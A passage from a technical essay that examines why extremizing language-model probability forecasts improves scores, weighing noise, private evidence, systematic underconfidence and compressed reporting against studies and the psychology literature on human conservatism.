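| Model | Single forecast | Average | Runs averaged | Implied spread | Factor at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (Bridgewater bot) | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 10 | 6.5 points | 1.02 |
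| GPT-5.1 | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 10 | 10 points | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 3 | 5.5 points | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 10 | 12.6 points | 1.07 |

The last two rows are the least certain. Dai and colleagues produced the single forecasts by making the models choose the most probable word at each step, so those forecasts aren't random draws from the same distribution as the averaged samples. Qwen3 8B had the largest gap of their seven models, and even its implied factor would move a 70% forecast only to 71%.

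Averaging more runs wouldn't change this much. If the runs are independent, averaging n of them removes all but 1/n of the variance from the expected Brier score, so five runs capture 80% of the possible gain and ten capture 90%. An unlimited number would have brought the Bridgewater bot's score to about 0.1135, still well above the 0.1076 it reached with extremizing. In a test on the team's 1,610 prediction-market questions, which drew from a pool of 50 forecasts per question, the score likewise improved sharply between one and five forecasts but only modestly between five and 15.

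Extremizing more on questions where the samples disagree more would magnify many of the worst errors, even though the formula seems to recommend more extremizing where there is more noise. Dai and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be less accurate on questions where a model's samples varied more, although the relationship weakened at the highest levels of disagreement.

### The median test

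Baron and colleagues point out that a median can help separate the effect of noise from that of private evidence. Converting log odds to probabilities compresses the scale near 0% and 100% but keeps the samples in order, so the same sample remains the median. For example, samples of 69.2%, 90% and 97.3% have a mean of 85.5% but a median of 90%. Averaging their log odds also gives 90%, though Baron and colleagues say only that this average "arguably" escapes the distortion. Private evidence affects all three averages, so if the median needs as much extremizing as the mean, noise is not the main reason.

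The test assumes that the noise is symmetric in log odds. If a model's samples scatter evenly in percentage points instead, their mean is already centered on the model's credence. The test also can't identify the other cause, because an underconfident model and a group of forecasters with different evidence both produce a median that is too close to 50%.

*AIA Forecaster* reports means and medians for three groups that answered the same 498 ForecastBench questions.

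| Forecasters | Forecasts per question | Mean | Median | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 49 on average | 0.1586 | 0.1450 | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters | 8 on average | 0.1123 | 0.1110 | 1.2% |
| Bridgewater bot | 10 | 0.1140 | 0.1138 | 0.2% |

The public's answers probably include many careless guesses and misunderstandings, and the median limits their influence. For example, if most people give an event 3% and a few give 50%, the mean can reach 8% while the median stays at 3%. The bot's runs have fewer errors of this kind, so the median improves little on the mean.

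The median is normally a noisier average than the mean, which with ten runs might worsen the bot's score by about 0.0002. The median instead scored 0.0002 better, so avoiding the distortion may have improved the score by about 0.0004. This is a sixteenth of the gain from extremizing, and a difference so small could easily be due to chance.

*AIA Forecaster* doesn't report a score for extremizing the bot's median, which is needed to complete the test. The closest available evidence is the score for extremizing the mean log odds by √3, which was 0.1085. If noise were the main problem, averaging in log odds would already have fixed most of it, and a further factor of √3 should have made the forecasts too extreme. Instead, the score was almost 5% better than that of the unextremized median. Scores for the mean log odds without extremizing, and a separately fitted factor for each kind of average,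 would show how much of the correction is due to noise.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* made a similar comparison for a human crowd on 899 Metaculus questions. It used a factor of 1.60 for the mean probability and 1.55 for the mean log odds. If noise were the main reason for extremizing this crowd, the factor for log odds should have been much closer to 1.

In a 2024 online discussion, a reader suggested a version of the noise explanation to the developers of an early language model forecasting system. The system's forecasts looked underconfident below 10% and above 90%. The reader suspected this was at least partly because the system combined its models' forecasts with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts before averaging. The reader also asked whether the developers had tried extremizing.

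The suggestion was reasonable, since noise distorts averages most near 0% and 100%. Trimming reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If five forecasts are 1%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 30%, the mean is 8.8%, the mean without the highest and lowest is 4.3%, and the median is 3%. The developers answered that they had not tried extremizing explicitly, but had averaged the system's forecasts with the human crowd's. The combined forecasts scored better than either alone, and the developers thought that combining them had essentially the same effect as extremizing on forecasts below 10%. But the crowd's forecasts also add information, so the better score doesn't show that the trimmed mean was making the system's forecasts worse. For the Bridgewater bot, at least, trimming made almost no difference to the score, which was 0.1142 with the trimmed mean.

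### Correcting before or after averaging

If averaging causes part of the problem, a bot maker might try to avoid it by extremizing each sample before averaging. The order makes no difference when the bot averages log odds, because multiplying every sample's log odds by a factor multiplies their mean by the same factor. The order does matter when the bot averages probabilities. With samples of 97.3% and 69.2%, averaging first and then extremizing by √3 gives 94.2%. Extremizing first gives samples of 99.8% and 80.3%, with a mean of 90.0%.

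Researchers compared these approaches on forecasts of 176 events by 1,401 volunteers. They fitted a slope and intercept for each approach, then scored it on events left out of the fitting. The percentages compare each approach's Brier score with that of a plain average.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
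| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| The same, with a separate correction for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Changing the order while still averaging probabilities made little difference. Averaging log odds instead helped more, as expected under the noise account, since volunteers' forecasts are likely to vary a lot. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 21.9% improvement ran from 8.8% to 35.4%, so the exact differences between methods are uncertain.

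Little of the gain seems to come from extremizing. In the version that averages log odds and applies the same correction to everyone, the fitted slope was only 1.16, while the intercept roughly halved the odds of Yes. Most of the events in the data did not happen, and the volunteers had given them too much probability. Averaging the samples' log odds is an easy way for a bot to guard against noise, provided that it caps the samples first. Without a cap, a single sample of 99.99% raises the combined forecast to about 90% when the other four samples are at 60%.

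## Whether language models are systematically underconfident about future events

Extremizing may work simply because the model's probabilities are too close to 50% to begin with. *AIA Forecaster* argues that language models hedge too much in this way. This explanation is simpler than private evidence and noise, which can make an average too cautious even if nothing is wrong with the model's own judgment. In published evidence, models look underconfident on some sets of questions and overconfident on others, and some of the apparent underconfidence is just caution from a model that knows little.

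### What counts as underconfidence

The test for underconfidence is the slope in Platt scaling, which fits a slope a and an intercept b to many single forecasts from one model and their outcomes. If a is clearly above 1, the model is underconfident on those questions. Language models are *systematically* underconfident if this holds for most models, on most kinds of question, with ordinary prompts.

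The fit has to use individual forecasts because averaging them can raise the slope by itself. It also needs an intercept to distinguish underconfidence from a bias toward Yes.

Many studies report only a calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. This has no sign, so it can't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. The Brier score sometimes can. Suppose a forecaster gives probability r to events that happen with frequency h. If the forecaster is underconfident, r lies between 50% and h, so

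(r − h)² + h(1 − h) < (0.5 − h)² + h(1 − h) = 0.25.

A forecaster who is underconfident at every level always scores better than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that scores worse than 0.25 must therefore have some problem other than underconfidence.

### Caution that comes from knowing less

A forecaster who knows little should stay close to the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. Suppose half the events in a set have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance. A professional can tell the two kinds apart and forecasts 90% and 10%. A bot puts only three-quarters of each kind in the right group. The events it considers likely happen 70% of the time (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%), so it should forecast 70% for those and 30% for the rest.

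The bot's forecasts are much closer to 50% than the professional's, but they are perfectly calibrated, with a slope of 1. Moving its 70% forecasts to 90% would worsen their Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. Improving the forecasts would require better information, which extremizing doesn't add.

In Metaculus's bot tournament in the third quarter of 2024, the professional forecasters were willing to forecast below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. The professionals were also better forecasters at the time, so the bots had good reason to be more cautious. We can't tell whether the bots were too cautious without comparing their forecasts with the outcomes.

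A similar problem affects *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions without any search results. On questions that resolved after the training cutoffs, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score equals the base-rate forecast's score minus the variance of the forecaster's predictions. To get the Claude models' scores, a calibrated model's forecasts would typically have to lie 15 to 18 percentage points from the base rate. Li and colleagues describe the leading models as converging on the same hedged predictions, but a calibrated model with so little information should make hedged predictions.

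*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds that most models give less extreme probabilities than prediction markets do. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely matches a market price close to 100%. But the comparison covers only outcomes that resolved Yes, which favors the better-informed forecaster. In the example above, the professional's average forecast for the events that happened is 82% and the bot's is 58%, although both are perfectly calibrated.

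Even so, lack of information is a less plausible explanation for the models' moderate forecasts here than in the Metaculus tournament, because the prompts included the market data. If events priced at 97% happen 97% of the time, and a model given the price but no further information forecasts 88%, the model is underconfident. Checking this would also require data on the markets that resolved No.

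### Human feedback as the cause

*AIA Forecaster* says the hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer when comparing its responses. People might well prefer balanced answers to bold ones, and a model that learns to write balanced answers could also hedge its probabilities. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it gives two excerpts from o3's written reasoning as examples of hedging.

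In the first, o3 forecasts whether an index of US corporate bonds will rise over the next month. It notes that the index rises in about 61% of months and starts from an estimate of 62%. It then lists reasons for caution, including a possible warning from the Federal Reserve about interest rates, and gives a final forecast of 60%. The second question is whether the swimmer César Cielo will still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, but the Paris Olympics fell within that month. o3 lowers its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge" against unknowns.

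These adjustments are small. Multiplying the log odds by 1.21 would turn 60% back into 62%, and a factor of 1.12 would turn 97% back into 98%. Both factors are well below √3 and the 2.27 that worked best for the bot in hindsight. The paper's methods section mentions a much larger distortion, in which an event with a true probability of 85% gets a forecast of 60%. Undoing that would take a factor of 4.3, but neither excerpt shows a distortion close to that size.

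In the bond example, o3 cites specific risks as reasons to lower its forecast, which is ordinary forecasting. Only the swimming example contains an explicit hedge, and swimmers do tend to break records at major meets. Both questions resolved Yes, so any reduction looks like a mistake in hindsight. A fair set of examples would also include questions where o3 lowered its forecast and the answer was No.

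Some people who built or studied early bots had a similar impression. In an online discussion of the 2024 Metaculus tournament, a reader suggested that the bots' forecasts were moderate because tuning had flattened the models' probabilities, and that untuned base models should be better calibrated. The organizers replied that they hadn't yet found a competitor who used a base model, so the tournament couldn't test the idea. A proper test would require giving the same questions to a model before and after tuning.

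The developers of an early forecasting system said that models avoid extreme values, such as those below 5%, even when the evidence supports them, but that this doesn't necessarily hurt calibration. Suppose a model gives 5% to a group of events, half of which have a 1% chance and half a 9% chance. About 5% of them happen, so the model is calibrated. Its forecasts lose some resolution because they don't separate the two kinds of event, but extremizing would lower every forecast in the group and make the score worse. If all the events had a 1% chance, the same 5% forecasts would be underconfident and extremizing would help.

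Other researchers blame human feedback for overconfidence instead. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* cites earlier work on confidence in answers, which it says shows that alignment training tends to make models overconfident. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, finds overconfidence about future events and suggests that pressure from human feedback is one of the causes. Human feedback could cause both underconfidence and overconfidence if people prefer confident answers to factual questions and balanced answers about the future. But because this explanation fits either result, it isn't much use without a comparison of models before and after training on human feedback.

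Overconfidence about facts is also weak evidence that a model's forecasts are overconfident. When a model answers a factual question, it chooses the answer that seems most likely and then rates its confidence in it. The answer it chooses will often be one whose probability it has overestimated. In a forecasting tournament, someone else chooses the event, so this source of overconfidence is absent.

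### What the prompt does

Whether a model is underconfident can depend on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares direct requests for a probability with a narrative prompt, which has the model make its prediction within a story. Models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1, for instance, was close to calibrated up to about 70% but much less calibrated above that. With the narrative prompt, however, two Claude Sonnet models gave 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

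The paper calls the Claude result extreme underconfidence, but extremizing can't correct it, because extremizing leaves a 50% forecast unchanged. Turning 50% into 80% takes an intercept of 1.39, which multiplies the odds of Yes by four. The same intercept would also raise the models' other forecasts, whether or not they need raising.

Advice to favor the status quo, like that in the Metaculus template prompt, can make forecasts more extreme. It might lower the forecast that a government will fall this month from 20% to 10%, because the status quo is No, or raise the forecast that a record will still stand from 90% to 95%, because the status quo is Yes. The advice would make a model's forecast more moderate only when its other evidence points strongly toward a change.

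An instruction to be uncertain is more likely to cause hedging. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to "widen uncertainty" if the news articles it receives are insufficient. The instruction doesn't specify which probability to move toward. Only 28.5% of the questions in the study's test set resolved Yes, so a model with no useful evidence should move toward 28.5%, but it might take the instruction to mean that it should move toward 50%. A bot maker could measure the effect by deleting the instruction and refitting the slope.

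Asking models to be calibrated isn't enough to make them calibrated. Nel told models in the prompt to be calibrated and explained that they should be right about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident, but the models were still overconfident.

### Overconfidence on Kalshi

Nel gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't search the web, and a forecaster with so little information should usually stay near the base rate, which was 40%. Claude Opus 4.5's high and low probabilities were too extreme. Events it gave a probability above 90% happened only 70% of the time, and events it gave a probability below 10% happened 19% of the time.

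The published results exaggerate the problem for some of the other models. The prompt asked for an answer of yes or no and then for a "confidence" from 0 to 100, defined as confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 on only one of the 300 questions, yet it answered 65% of them correctly. If it had answered yes to nearly everything, it would have been right only about 40% of the time. It must often have answered no and then given its confidence in no rather than in yes, so the scoring would have counted "no, 95" as a 95% chance of yes.

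The study also reports each model's average confidence, calculated from the larger of the number and 100 minus the number. This average is the same under both readings, so readers can still compare it with the share of answers that were right.

| Model | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Gap | Numbers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 59% |
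| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 39% |

All five models were still overconfident. The standard error of each gap is a little under 3 points, so the result is clear for every model except Claude, whose gap is about 1.7 standard errors.

Claude mostly followed the instructions, so its results allow a rough estimate of the slope. Fitting Platt scaling to its forecasts in ten groups gives a slope of about 0.48, which would turn a 90% forecast into something near 70%. This is probably too low, because some of Claude's numbers also seem to be the wrong way round. A factor of about 0.74 would bring its average confidence down to its share of right answers. Either way, this version of Claude needed its forecasts moved toward 50%. Noise could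 partly explain why the slope is below 1, but noise as small as the Bridgewater bot's would lower a calibrated model's slope only to about 0.94.

These results cover models without search, whereas most competitive bots retrieve news before forecasting. A model might be overconfident when it lacks good evidence and underconfident when it has it. But the results rule out a general tendency to hedge, because a model with that tendency should hedge most when it has no recent information.

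### How question difficulty can reverse the result

A model that forecasts the same way on every question can look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Suppose it forecasts 75% whenever the evidence seems to favor an event and 25% whenever the evidence seems to count against it. The evidence points the right way 85% of the time on easy questions and 65% of the time on hard ones, but the model can't tell which questions are easy. The best extremizing factor then depends on what share of the questions are easy.

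| Share of easy questions | How often the model's 75% events happen | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.26 |
| 100% | 85% | 1.58 |

Every row uses the same model, which would appear underconfident if tested only on easy questions and overconfident if tested only on hard ones.

Benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a long-standing record will survive another month, while traders on prediction markets tend to choose questions that are still in doubt. *AIA Forecaster* describes its 1,610 market questions as significantly harder than ForecastBench, and its bot scored 0.1258 on them, against 0.1076 on the ForecastBench questions where extremizing by √3 helped. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in performance.

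The calibration of human forecasts also varies between sets of questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* reports an average slope for Polymarket prices of 1.45 on politics but 1.06 on sports. In one of its examples, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of about 83%. A language model with a slope of 1.45 on political questions would be as underconfident as these traders.

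Luck, like question difficulty, can make forecasts look underconfident. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four AI agents on live forecasts of the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident about the result they considered most likely, with calibration errors between 0.068 for Gemini and 0.116 for Claude. Those results may have happened unusually often by chance in this one tournament, although live forecasts seem to be good evidence for underconfidence.

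But the favorites also won more often than the betting odds implied. Someone who bet $100 on the market's favorite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, or about 10%. Bookmakers set odds so that this strategy normally loses money. A forecaster who copied the market's probabilities would have looked underconfident too. With 104 matches, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points, so a few more upsets would have removed much of the effect.

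### Training on outcomes

If models are miscalibrated because of how developers train them, training on the outcomes of real events should help. Turtel and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions drawn from the news. For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts. The researchers used a scoring rule to grade the forecasts against the outcome, and the training made the better-scoring ones more likely. They repeated the process with five strictly proper scoring rules and tested each version of the model on 965 other questions.

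The scores are the log, Brier and spherical scores and two from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The last column of the table is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
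| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

Every version beat the original model, and all but one roughly halved the calibration error. The exception, Beta(8,8), puts little weight on errors far from 50%. The Brier-trained version's small lead over the log-trained one is probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated each kind of training three times, the log version had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. It also had the lower average calibration error, though one of its three runs did worse than the best Brier run.

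Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the original model's calibration error only from 0.110 to 0.107, so its errors weren't mainly noise. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each version's improvement into less bias (forecasts being too high or too low overall), less noise and more information. The reduction in bias contributed most in all five versions, although for Beta(8,8) the gain in information contributed almost as much.

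The trained models also used low probabilities much more often than the original model. Since only 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, the original model had probably been giving Yes too much probability. A negative intercept would correct that bias, but the bias is weak evidence about the slope. The original model could also have been underconfident, but the study doesn't report slopes, and its results don't show that it was.

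*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that training on forecasting questions improved calibration, including on other popular benchmarks. The training questions were open-ended instead of yes-or-no, so the model can't simply have learned how often the answer is Yes. This suggests that part of the miscalibration is a general tendency that training can change, but the improvement could have come from correcting either overconfidence or underconfidence.

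### The biology results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports systematic underconfidence in both open and leading commercial models. The models read up to 16 experimental results and then estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a particular line of cancer cells. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of the four models that had not been trained on the task by 0.077 to 0.102, but lowered those of three trained versions by only 0.001 to 0.007.

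This result supports extremizing less strongly than it appears to, because the four untrained models originally scored between 0.277 and 0.334, worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Forecasts whose only fault is being too close to 50% can't score that badly. The paper uses "underconfident" to mean that the stated probabilities were too low, that is, the hypotheses were true more often than they implied.

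Claude Opus 5's calibration error on the drug questions was 0.33. If nearly all of that error was in the same direction, as the paper's description suggests, Claude's average forecast was about 17% on a set where half the hypotheses were true. Extremizing a forecast of 17% by √3 would lower it to 6%, but the models' forecasts needed to be raised with a large positive intercept.

The low forecasts may be reasonable, because only about 9% of measurements in the original drug data show a significant effect. The researchers chose hypotheses so that half would be true, which makes the test easier to interpret but unrepresentative of ordinary biology. A model that accounts for the fact that most drugs don't affect most genes would start from a low probability. Moving from a base rate of 9% to one of 50% requires adding 2.3 to the log odds of every forecast, even if the evidence is weighted perfectly.

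The differences between subjects fit this explanation. Claude's calibration error was also high, at 0.31, on questions about which genes cancer cells need to grow, where only about 10% of the original pairs are positive. It was 0.08 on genetic associations, which came from a catalog of mostly positive findings. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly, so the base rate may not explain all of the error.

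The paper doesn't give the fitted slopes, but it includes related evidence. It compares how much each new experimental result changes a model's log odds with how much it should change them. A value of 1 means the changes are the right size, and a lower value means they are too large. Every model scored below 1. The untrained Qwen3 model scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first, so its changes were about eight times too large. The paper acknowledges that random variation between samples exaggerates this. Still, a model that overreacts to evidence is more likely to need a slope below 1 than above it.

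The trained versions seem to have learned the test's base rate, in addition to anything more general they learned. When the researchers trained a version on two of the subjects and tested it on the third, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. All three subjects had the same artificial 50:50 split between true and false hypotheses, which the paper suggests may be why the calibration carried over.

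### Models, prompts and question sets

Some models seem more cautious than others. Claude was the least overconfident of the five models on Kalshi and the most underconfident of the four agents at the World Cup, and the Claude models were the ones that moved to 50% under the narrative prompt. These were different versions of Claude in different setups, so the pattern could be a coincidence. If it is real, caution is partly a stable trait of a model family. Whether a cautious model is underconfident, or just less overconfident than other models, depends on the questions.

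The best evidence of real underconfidence comes from o3 in the Bridgewater bot, because noise and private evidence probably don't explain all the extremizing its forecasts needed. But the superforecasters needed most of the same correction on the same questions, which suggests that the question set is a large part of the reason. Extremizing by √3, which helped o3, made GPT-5.1's forecasts slightly worse in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*.

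Underconfidence is therefore better described as a property of a particular combination of model, prompt and question set. To separate the effects of the three, researchers would need to give several models the same questions from several sources, with two or three prompts, and report the slope and intercept of the models' single forecasts for every combination. If most of the slopes were above 1, the general claim that language models are underconfident would be right. Until then, a bot maker who finds a slope of 1.5 on last season's questions has a reason to extremize forecasts on similar questions this season, but not to expect the same slope from a new model or in a harder tournament.

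## Whether stated probabilities are a compressed form of an underlying credence

A model that states a probability of 70% might have an underlying credence of 81%. In that case the credence would need no correction, and extremizing would work by undoing the model's tendency to state probabilities too close to 50%.

The hypothesis is that the model has a credence c and writes g(c), where g is an increasing function that moves c closer to 50%. In the simplest version, g multiplies the log odds of c by a constant below 1. If the constant is 1/√3, or about 0.58, the model writes 70% when its credence is 81.3% and 90% when its credence is 97.8%. Extremizing the stated probabilities by √3 recovers the credences.

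Training that rewards cautious-sounding answers acts on what a model writes, so it could plausibly make the model's stated probabilities more moderate while leaving its other behavior, such as its choice between two plans, as confident as before. It is hard to distinguish such a model from one whose beliefs are also moderate.

### Why forecasts and outcomes can't settle it

Suppose that events with a stated probability of 70% happen 81% of the time. Very different models could leave this record.

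| Credence | Stated probability | How often the events happen | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 81% | Underconfident, reports its credence |
| 76% | 70% | 81% | Underconfident, compresses a little |
| 81% | 70% | 81% | Calibrated, compresses |
| 90% | 70% | 81% | Overconfident, compresses a lot |

The model in the last row is overconfident, yet its forecasts still need extremizing.

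Let g be the compression function that turns the model's credence c into its stated probability r. Let f(c) be how often events happen when the credence is c, and h(r) how often they happen when the stated probability is r. An analyst can measure h but not f or g, and the data constrain those two only through the equation f(c) = h(g(c)). For any proposed g, there is therefore an f that fits the record perfectly. More resolved questions make the estimate of h more precise, but they don't help to separate f from g.

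The record shows what someone else should believe on hearing the forecast. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a weather forecaster whose 30% forecasts come before rain only 20% of the time. A person who hears "30%" might do best to assume 20%. They can make this correction without a theory of the forecaster's mind, just as someone can add two degrees to the reading of a thermometer that runs two degrees low without knowing how it works. In the same way, 81% may be the right number for a bot's user to act on, even if nothing in the model corresponds to a belief of 81%.

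### The same dispute about people

Psychologists argued over a similar question in the 1960s, using experiments with a known correct answer. For example, a bag is equally likely to hold 70% red chips or 70% blue chips, and a series of draws produces four more red chips than blue. The odds that the bag is mostly red are then (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. People usually adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern psychologists called *conservatism*.

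Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people's estimates were closest to the correct ones when they stated odds on a logarithmic scale. Participants were also less conservative under a logarithmic payoff than under a quadratic one, although both reward honest reports. If people were simply reporting their beliefs, neither the scale nor the choice between these payoffs should matter much. But payoffs also affect how hard people try and how much they learn, so this evidence is only suggestive.

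The two main explanations for conservatism at the time were that people underrate each piece of evidence, or that they rate each piece correctly but combine the pieces badly. *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) proposed instead that people process the evidence well but are reluctant to state extreme numbers.

In Du Charme's first experiment, 26 students saw heights drawn from either American men or women. After each height, they gave the odds on which group it came from, using a lever with a logarithmic scale that ran to a million to one. These are some of the median answers when the starting odds were even.

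| Evidence | Correct odds | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| One height, near the middle | 1.9 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| One extreme height | 7,700 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| Seven heights | 6.4 million to 1 | 45 to 1 |

Answers were nearly correct up to odds of about 10 to 1 and far too moderate beyond that. A single extreme height was enough to produce conservatism, so the problem wasn't in combining many pieces of evidence. The same height changed people's odds less when the odds were already extreme, and its effect there had to be multiplied by 1.47 to match its effect near even odds. A second experiment, which used the lengths of fictitious fish instead of human heights, produced a similar curve.

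Another result complicates what looks like good evidence for compressed reports. When Du Charme set the starting odds at 100 to 1, the students revised them almost correctly up to nearly 1,000 to 1, which a dislike of large numbers can't explain. Du Charme tentatively concluded that people resist moving far from the odds they are given, whatever those odds are. The same curves would appear if people could use only a limited amount of evidence correctly, in which case their beliefs would be too moderate as well as their reports.

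If language models compressed their reports as these students did, extremizing would help most above 91% and below 9%. Yet the Bridgewater bot gained most from extremizing moderate forecasts, the range where the students were accurate. The students' answers also stayed close to the starting odds, so the equivalent correction for a bot would push forecasts away from the base rate rather than away from 50%.

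Later work showed that reluctance to report extreme numbers can't be the whole explanation for people. In 1992 the psychologists Griffin and Tversky gave people samples in which 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 6 of 9 or 10 of 17 results favored one hypothesis. The lead is three results in every case, so the correct answer is the same, but people gave less extreme answers for the larger samples. If g is fixed, the same belief always produces the same report, so their beliefs must have differed between samples.

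*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* points out that even an error in the belief itself can have more than one cause. Suppose someone should start at even odds and then sees evidence worth 4 to 1. The correct answer is 80%, but they say 67%, or 2 to 1. They may have treated the evidence as worth only 2 to 1, or they may have started from odds of 1 to 2 and used the evidence correctly. They may also believe 80% and report a compressed figure. A single answer can't distinguish between these explanations.

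### Distortion in log odds

The formula for compression in log odds also has a history in psychology. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, a 2025 model of how people rate their confidence, uses a version that Zhang and Maloney proposed in 2012:

ln(π/(1 − π)) = γ × ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − γ) × ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

Here p is the undistorted probability, π is the distorted one, and p₀ is the probability that the distortion leaves unchanged. If p₀ is 50%, the last term is zero, and extremizing by √3 would undo the compression from a γ of 0.58. If p₀ is 10%, the same γ pulls every probability toward 10%, so 30% becomes about 20%.

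The formula doesn't show whether the distortion is in the belief or in the report. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 22 people watched a changing display and reported a relative frequency from the last image. Most of them overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. The paper attributes this distortion to how the brain encodes uncertainty before a person chooses a number. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* proposes that people represent probabilities on an internal log-odds scale with a limited range.

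On either account, there may be no undistorted credence behind the report. A person who sees a frequency of 90% and represents it as 80% has no hidden belief in 90%. If something similar happens inside a language model, the model is underconfident, but its stated probabilities may still describe its beliefs accurately.

### What a coherent forecaster expects of its own record

A forecaster is *coherent* if its probabilities obey the rules of probability and it updates them by Bayes' theorem. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast is certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

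Let pᵢ be the forecast for day i and xᵢ the outcome, 1 or 0. Because pᵢ is the forecaster's own probability for the event given everything it knows that morning, it assigns the error xᵢ − pᵢ an expected value of zero. Among the days with a forecast of 70%, or any other days that someone could identify in advance, each error therefore has an expected value of zero given the earlier ones, so the errors tend to cancel. If the number of such days grows without limit, the forecaster gives probability 1 to their average error approaching zero.

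The same reasoning applies to finite records. After making 400 forecasts of 70%, the forecaster expects 70% of the events to happen, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The forecaster would therefore consider a frequency of 81%, almost five standard errors higher, nearly impossible.

A bot's stated probabilities may be its credences even if the events it gives a 70% chance keep happening 81% of the time. A coherent believer who saw those outcomes would have noticed the gap and adjusted, but a bot typically starts each question with no memory of how its earlier forecasts turned out. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if it has feedback on all earlier outcomes, but without feedback expects this only under a further condition. The result for forecasters with feedback therefore doesn't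 directly apply to the bot.

For example, suppose a model gives each of 400 stocks a 70% chance of rising this month, and also forecasts that they will mostly rise or fall together. These forecasts imply 280 rises on average, but the actual number is likely to be far from 280. A month in which 324 stocks rise, or 81%, would therefore be unsurprising given the model's forecasts.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that coherence does not guarantee calibration either, because every coherent forecaster would be uncalibrated under some sequence of outcomes. Suppose it rains on exactly those days when the forecast probability of rain is below 50%. Any fixed method of forecasting would then have a terrible record. The forecaster's certainty that it will be calibrated comes from its own beliefs about the weather, which can be wrong. *The calibration question* argues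 that a forecaster may reasonably attribute part of a bad record to luck, as long as it also considers that its knowledge may have been inadequate.

A model that doesn't learn from its record can therefore report sincerely and still show a predictable bias. The bias is harder to reconcile with sincerity if the model has seen the record. A bot maker could put the results of several hundred earlier forecasts into the prompt and ask for new forecasts. A coherent model that considered the new questions similar would change a forecast of 70% to something near 81%. If it agreed that the record was relevant and still wrote 70%, we would have reason to doubt that 70% was its credence. A change to 81% would be less informative, because the model might have changed its belief or only how it reports it.

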